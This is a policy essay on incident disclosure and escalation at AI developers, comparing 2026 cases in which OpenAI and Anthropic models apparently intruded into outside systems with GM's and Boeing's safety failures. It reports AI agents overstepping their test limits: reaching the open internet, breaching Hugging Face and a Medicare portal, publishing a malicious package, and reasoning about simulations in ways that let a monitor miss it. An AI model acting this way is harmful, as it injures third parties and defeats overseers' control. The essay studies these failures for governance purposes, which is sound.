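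The warning slowed down again after it reached the Australian government. OpenAI had sent it to an inbox for tips from the public, which Services Australia's security staff checked once a day. They confirmed the weakness on September 15 and rated its impact "low". The prime minister's office heard on September 19, 38 days after OpenAI recorded the intrusion. The government had had the warning for nine of those days. An email to a general inbox technically satisfies a duty to notify, but it is a poor way to escalate a warning because the people who read that inbox can do little except pass the message on.

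Richard Marles, who was acting prime minister at the time, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September. Marles said Altman did not mention the matter. It isn't clear whether Altman knew. If he didn't, OpenAI has to explain why nobody told him, just as GM had to explain why nobody told its general counsel, Michael Millikin.

### How the two companies disclosed their intrusions

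| Intrusion | When it happened | Company identified it | Company told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 20 |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | June 18 | By August 12 | September 10 |
| Anthropic: first three | From April | July 24 | July 27 (one organization could not be reached) |
| Anthropic: fourth | January | August | By September |

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it linked its models to the breach, and told the public a day later. But Hugging Face had already detected the attack itself, published a notice on July 16 and gone to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A company gains little by keeping quiet once a victim is publicly looking for the culprit. The Medicare case is the better test of OpenAI's disclosure habits, because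 the victim there had noticed nothing.

Anthropic's victims had noticed nothing either, and Anthropic told them within three days. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30, six days after the discovery. It was much slower to detect the intrusions. The earliest of the three had gone unnoticed for about three months and the fourth for about seven. Anthropic began looking on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and said that the announcement was the reason. One company's disclosure exposed another's failure within days, which is a good argument for telling the public as well as the victim. GM's recall and Boeing's grounding offer no such clear example.

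Disclosing quickly made Anthropic's first account less accurate. The July account relied heavily on what the models had written in their reasoning about being in a simulation. Anthropic later withdrew its stronger claims about what the models had believed and said that its wish to disclose quickly had limited the first analysis. For some weeks, outsiders therefore had an account that understated the most serious case, in which a model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. But the victims could act on the early notice even though the explanation was wrong. Taking longer does not guarantee accuracy, since OpenAI took 29 days over the Medicare email and still got a fact wrong.

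OpenAI has published more than Anthropic about who inside the company saw what. Its report includes the late May sighting and the June 27 advice, both of which reflect poorly on the company. Anthropic said in July that neither it nor Irregular had known of the open internet connection. In a letter of September 2, Greg Casar, a member of Congress, asked for more detail, including whether anyone had seen unexpected network traffic before July 23 (Casar, 2026). He also complained that Anthropic had not fully answered his questions about its rules for escalating incidents to leadership, and cited OpenAI's admission about May as a reason to press Anthropic harder.

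Both companies chose what to publish, so outside investigators matter here as much as they did at GM. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research published their own report on the models' behavior in the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic has signed an agreement giving METR access to transcripts and to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended.

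### Do lawsuits shape what AI companies write down?

Disclosure brought legal trouble quickly. On August 3, thirteen days after OpenAI named itself, the Attorneys General of 15 states (2026) wrote to Altman about an "inability or unwillingness" to ensure the safety of its products. An employee watching this could conclude that honesty gets a company into trouble. But the Medicare case suggests that disclosing late makes the trouble worse, since much of the anger in Australia was about the delay.

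There is little direct evidence that such worries have stopped a warning inside OpenAI or Anthropic. According to OpenAI's report, the company's outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, were "retained to assist counsel". GM also hired an expert this way in the Melton lawsuit, while its engineers paused their own inquiry. The arrangement does not seem to have done the same harm at OpenAI, where engineers kept working and the company published a long report five weeks after its first announcement.

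The most direct allegations concern Meta, which develops AI models, although the disputed research was about children using its virtual reality products and social networks. In September 2025 two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a Senate subcommittee that the company had suppressed evidence of harm to children in virtual reality. Current and former employees gave Congress documents that included advice to involve lawyers in sensitive research, so that attorney-client privilege might protect the studies, and to avoid describing findings as illegal or non-compliant. GM had similarly advised its engineers in 2008 to avoid the word "defect".

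Meta denied the allegations and said its critics had used a few examples to build a false narrative. It said that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, in its headset division. The number of studies is relevant to the claim that Meta suppressed research altogether, but not to whether lawyers changed what the studies reported.

In October 2025, in a separate case over social media and teenagers, Judge Yvonne Williams of the District of Columbia Superior Court ruled that Meta could not use privilege to withhold certain messages in which its lawyers had advised researchers on their findings. She applied the exception for advice that furthers a crime or fraud, concluding that the lawyers had advised staff to block or limit findings to reduce Meta's liability. Meta replied that these were ordinary discussions with lawyers and that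 nobody had deleted any findings. In the GM case, Jesse Furman had found no evidence of such a purpose in the advice GM's lawyers received. Williams decided what evidence the District could use, not whether Meta had broken the law. Still, her ruling is stronger evidence than anything in the GM record that lawyers tried to influence the content of safety research.

### What starts the reporting clock

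A carmaker has five working days to report a defect after it decides that the defect affects safety, and the GM case shows that a company can go years without deciding. Under the new AI laws, most reporting deadlines start when the developer learns of a problem.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. A deadline that runs from discovery is harder to postpone than one that runs from a decision, but someone still has to judge that the event counts as a critical safety incident. The definition is narrow, covering deaths and injuries from a loss of control or from stolen model weights, harm from a catastrophic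 risk, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases such a risk.

The Medicare intrusion probably falls outside that definition, since it injured nobody and seems to have involved no deception of OpenAI. Whether the Hugging Face case falls within it is arguable. Even where the law applies, developers report to California, not to the victim, so SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to notify the Australian government.

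New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. In the text the legislature passed in 2025, the period began when a developer learned of an incident or of facts that supported a reasonable belief that one had occurred. When Governor Kathy Hochul announced amendments that December, her office described the period as running from the company's determination that an incident had occurred. The starting point matters more than the number of hours, because a company that already has the facts can still put off a determination, as GM did.

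The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of between two and 15 days depending on the harm, with five for a serious cybersecurity breach. The deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonably likely link is enough. Of the reporting rules discussed here, this one is the hardest to delay by putting off a decision. Its main weakness is that the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the models behind the worst of the 2026 intrusions at OpenAI were internal models that the company did not plan to release.

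An Australian ministerial adviser, quoting press reports in September, said OpenAI would publish incidents "ready for disclosure" within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. This timetable had the same weakness as the older cases, because whoever decides that an incident is ready also decides when the six days begin.

None of these deadlines starts if the developer doesn't look for problems. Jennifer Arlen argues that searching can raise a company's expected penalty, and her argument applies to a law that punishes late reports but not a failure to search. A law could shorten a delay like the first 55 days of the Medicare case only by requiring developers to review their agents' activity within a fixed time. Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches, and Australia's government may introduce AI safety legislation in 2027, so lawmakers still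 have a chance to add a duty to review.

SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who report concerns, but it mainly protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who finds a message board during a training run might not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law could help if the engineer reports a breach of law. SB 53 also requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel, update the person who used it every month, and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. The monthly update is an improvement on Boeing's practice, since employees there often never learned what had happened to their reports.

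New York relies largely on its general labor law, which protects employees who reasonably believe that an activity breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to the public. The EU's whistleblower directive now covers breaches of the AI Act and lets people report directly to a regulator. In all three places, protection is weakest for employees whose concerns are serious but don't yet involve a breach or a clear public danger, and most of the early warnings at GM and Boeing were of this kind.

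### Practices that answer a failure

AI developers first need a named person who can stop a run. Valukas could not establish who had made GM's decisions about the switch, and at OpenAI the June 27 alert ended with advice from whoever was on call. OpenAI now plans to specify who can pause an activity and who can approve restarting it. It would be sensible to give those two powers to different people, so that the person who wants the results cannot end the pause alone. False alarms would mean lost work, and developers would have to pay for a deputy to be available every night and weekend. The best objection is that Boeing also had a named person, Teal, who approved the MCAS redesign without the facts he needed. Naming someone helps only if staff must tell that person about every alert above a set level and record that they did so.

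That person also needs a deadline that starts running before anyone knows the cause. GM's consent order forbids waiting for a cause or a remedy, but sets no date. OpenAI's new rule for its most severe alerts is stricter. Responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under such a rule, uncertainty would no longer be a reason to let a test continue, as it was on June 27. A second deadline could allow perhaps three days to privately notify anyone whose systems an agent may have entered. Anthropic gave notice within that time in July.

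Early notices will sometimes be wrong, and too many would lead recipients to ignore them. This risk is serious, given that a single email at Services Australia went unread for a day and a half. The sender can reduce it by marking what is confirmed and what isn't, telephoning someone with authority, and correcting the notice later. Severity labels are also a weak point, because if the 30-minute limit applies only to "severe" alerts, someone under pressure can label an alert moderate, much as GM's engineers called a stall an inconvenience.

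Developers will still need these rules even with better monitoring software. OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring system, if it had been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, but its staff already had the June 27 alert two weeks before the break-in.

Some managers and colleagues will still explain warnings away, so employees need a route around the normal chain. Boeing's authorized representatives questioned MCAS and got answers from people who could not order a redesign. A developer could let any employee, including a contractor, take a concern to a safety officer outside the project and then to a named director. For those who do not trust the company, an outside recipient would be better, much as NASA collects reports from pilots. This takes staff time and carries some risk of leaks. However, Pierson reached Boeing's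 chief executive, general counsel and board and changed nothing, so whoever raises a concern should also get a reasoned answer by a set deadline.

Lawyers can help if someone asks them to look across claims. GM's lawyers valued each crash separately, and the one who finally noticed the ignition pattern did so largely on his own initiative. An AI developer could have an engineer and a lawyer meet once a month to read all injury claims, security complaints and notices from other companies together, however small the sums. This would take little time. The strongest objection is that it would create a document plaintiffs would want, which a company may prefer not to have. Privilege can protect the lawyers' advice but not the underlying facts, which must go to the engineers in any case. A second objection, Slavitt's, is that patterns look obvious only afterwards. The review should therefore look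 for a shared mechanism, as in the two GM crashes with the same unexplained "anomaly", rather than wait for a statistical trend.

Plain wording is easy to introduce. A company can tell staff to state the worst credible result, how sure they are and what they saw, and can explicitly allow words such as "dangerous". It should also stop reviewers from relying on a reassuring description. Boeing presented MCAS as part of an older system, and Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed its most serious incident because the model's written reasoning repeatedly described the environment as simulated. One objection is that plain words can be quoted against the company in court. A better one is that they may achieve nothing, like the blunt 2005 email about the Impala's switch. Plain wording is worth having mainly because the other practices depend on it.

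Finally, directors need safety reports at fixed times, whether or not managers have good news. Boeing's board allegedly got no regular safety reports, and GM's board got reports on "quality" that left out the danger. A useful report would list every open warning with its age, every refused request for a pause, and how much of the agents' activity nobody has reviewed. OpenAI already has a board-level safety committee, so it would not need a new body for this. Directors would have to spend time on technical detail, and would become easier to sue once they knew of a danger. But staying ignorant would only partly protect them, because Delaware's courts let shareholders sue directors who made no effort to find out. A stronger objection is that managers write the reports, so the head of safety should be able to add to them and to speak to directors without the chief executive in the room.

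### Should executives face prosecution?

Supporters of personal criminal liability point out that companies pay the fines for decisions that individuals make. No GM employee faced charges over the switch. The civil penalty under SB 53 is at most $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company that trains the most advanced models. An executive who might go to prison has a reason to ask awkward questions, and a subordinate has a reason to report bad news in writing instead of keeping it to themselves.

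Opponents reply that the threat of prison does little to deter people who see no serious danger, and most of those who misjudged the switch and MCAS seem not to have seen one. They also expect fear of prosecution to change what people write. Protection from punishment seems to encourage pilots to report problems, and the researchers and engineers who run safety tests would be the first to know something incriminating. Prosecutors may also settle for prosecuting someone junior, as they arguably did with Mark Forkner in the MAX case. If safety jobs carry the most legal risk, good people may avoid them.

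A law that makes it a crime to knowingly hide a danger is the easiest to defend as fair. After the GM recalls, several senators proposed one, the Hide No Harm Act of 2014, which did not pass. It might have worried the GM staff who understood the defect from 2012, but it would not have applied to a general counsel who had never heard of the lawsuits. Such a law also gives senior people a reason to avoid learning about dangers.

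The "responsible corporate officer" doctrine, which American courts apply to food and drug law, is at the other extreme. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse. Prosecutors had to show that he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem, not that he had intended it. Ignorance is no defense under such a rule. But Arlen's problem then applies to executives personally, because one who orders a thorough search may uncover the violation for which he or she is prosecuted. Prison is also hard to justify for a failure that nobody yet knows how to prevent, and much AI misbehavior is of this kind.

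A duty to certify avoids more of these difficulties. Since 2002, chief executives and finance chiefs of American public companies have had to certify their financial reports, and knowingly signing a false certification is a crime. An executive at an AI company could sign a quarterly statement that the company had reviewed a stated share of its agents' activity, that the executive had read the list of open warnings, and that the company had sent all the notices it owed. Signing falsely or without having checked would be an offense, so ignorance would not protect the executive. A thorough search would not add to the executive's risk, provided the company reported what it found.

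Of the three forms, this one gives executives the least reason to stay ignorant. Its main danger is the GM salute, since executives may demand signatures from everyone below them until the certificate shows only that others have signed. A law could limit this by requiring the executive to state personally which warnings he or she had read and what the company had done about each. Prison would be best reserved for lying, destroying evidence and retaliation, and fines or a ban from office would be better for carelessness.

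Certification might well have shortened the 29 days when OpenAI knew about the Medicare portal but had not told Australia, especially if a signature had been due at the end of August. It probably would not have changed the decision on June 27, when the on-call staff concluded, apparently honestly and within a day of the alert, that the test could continue.
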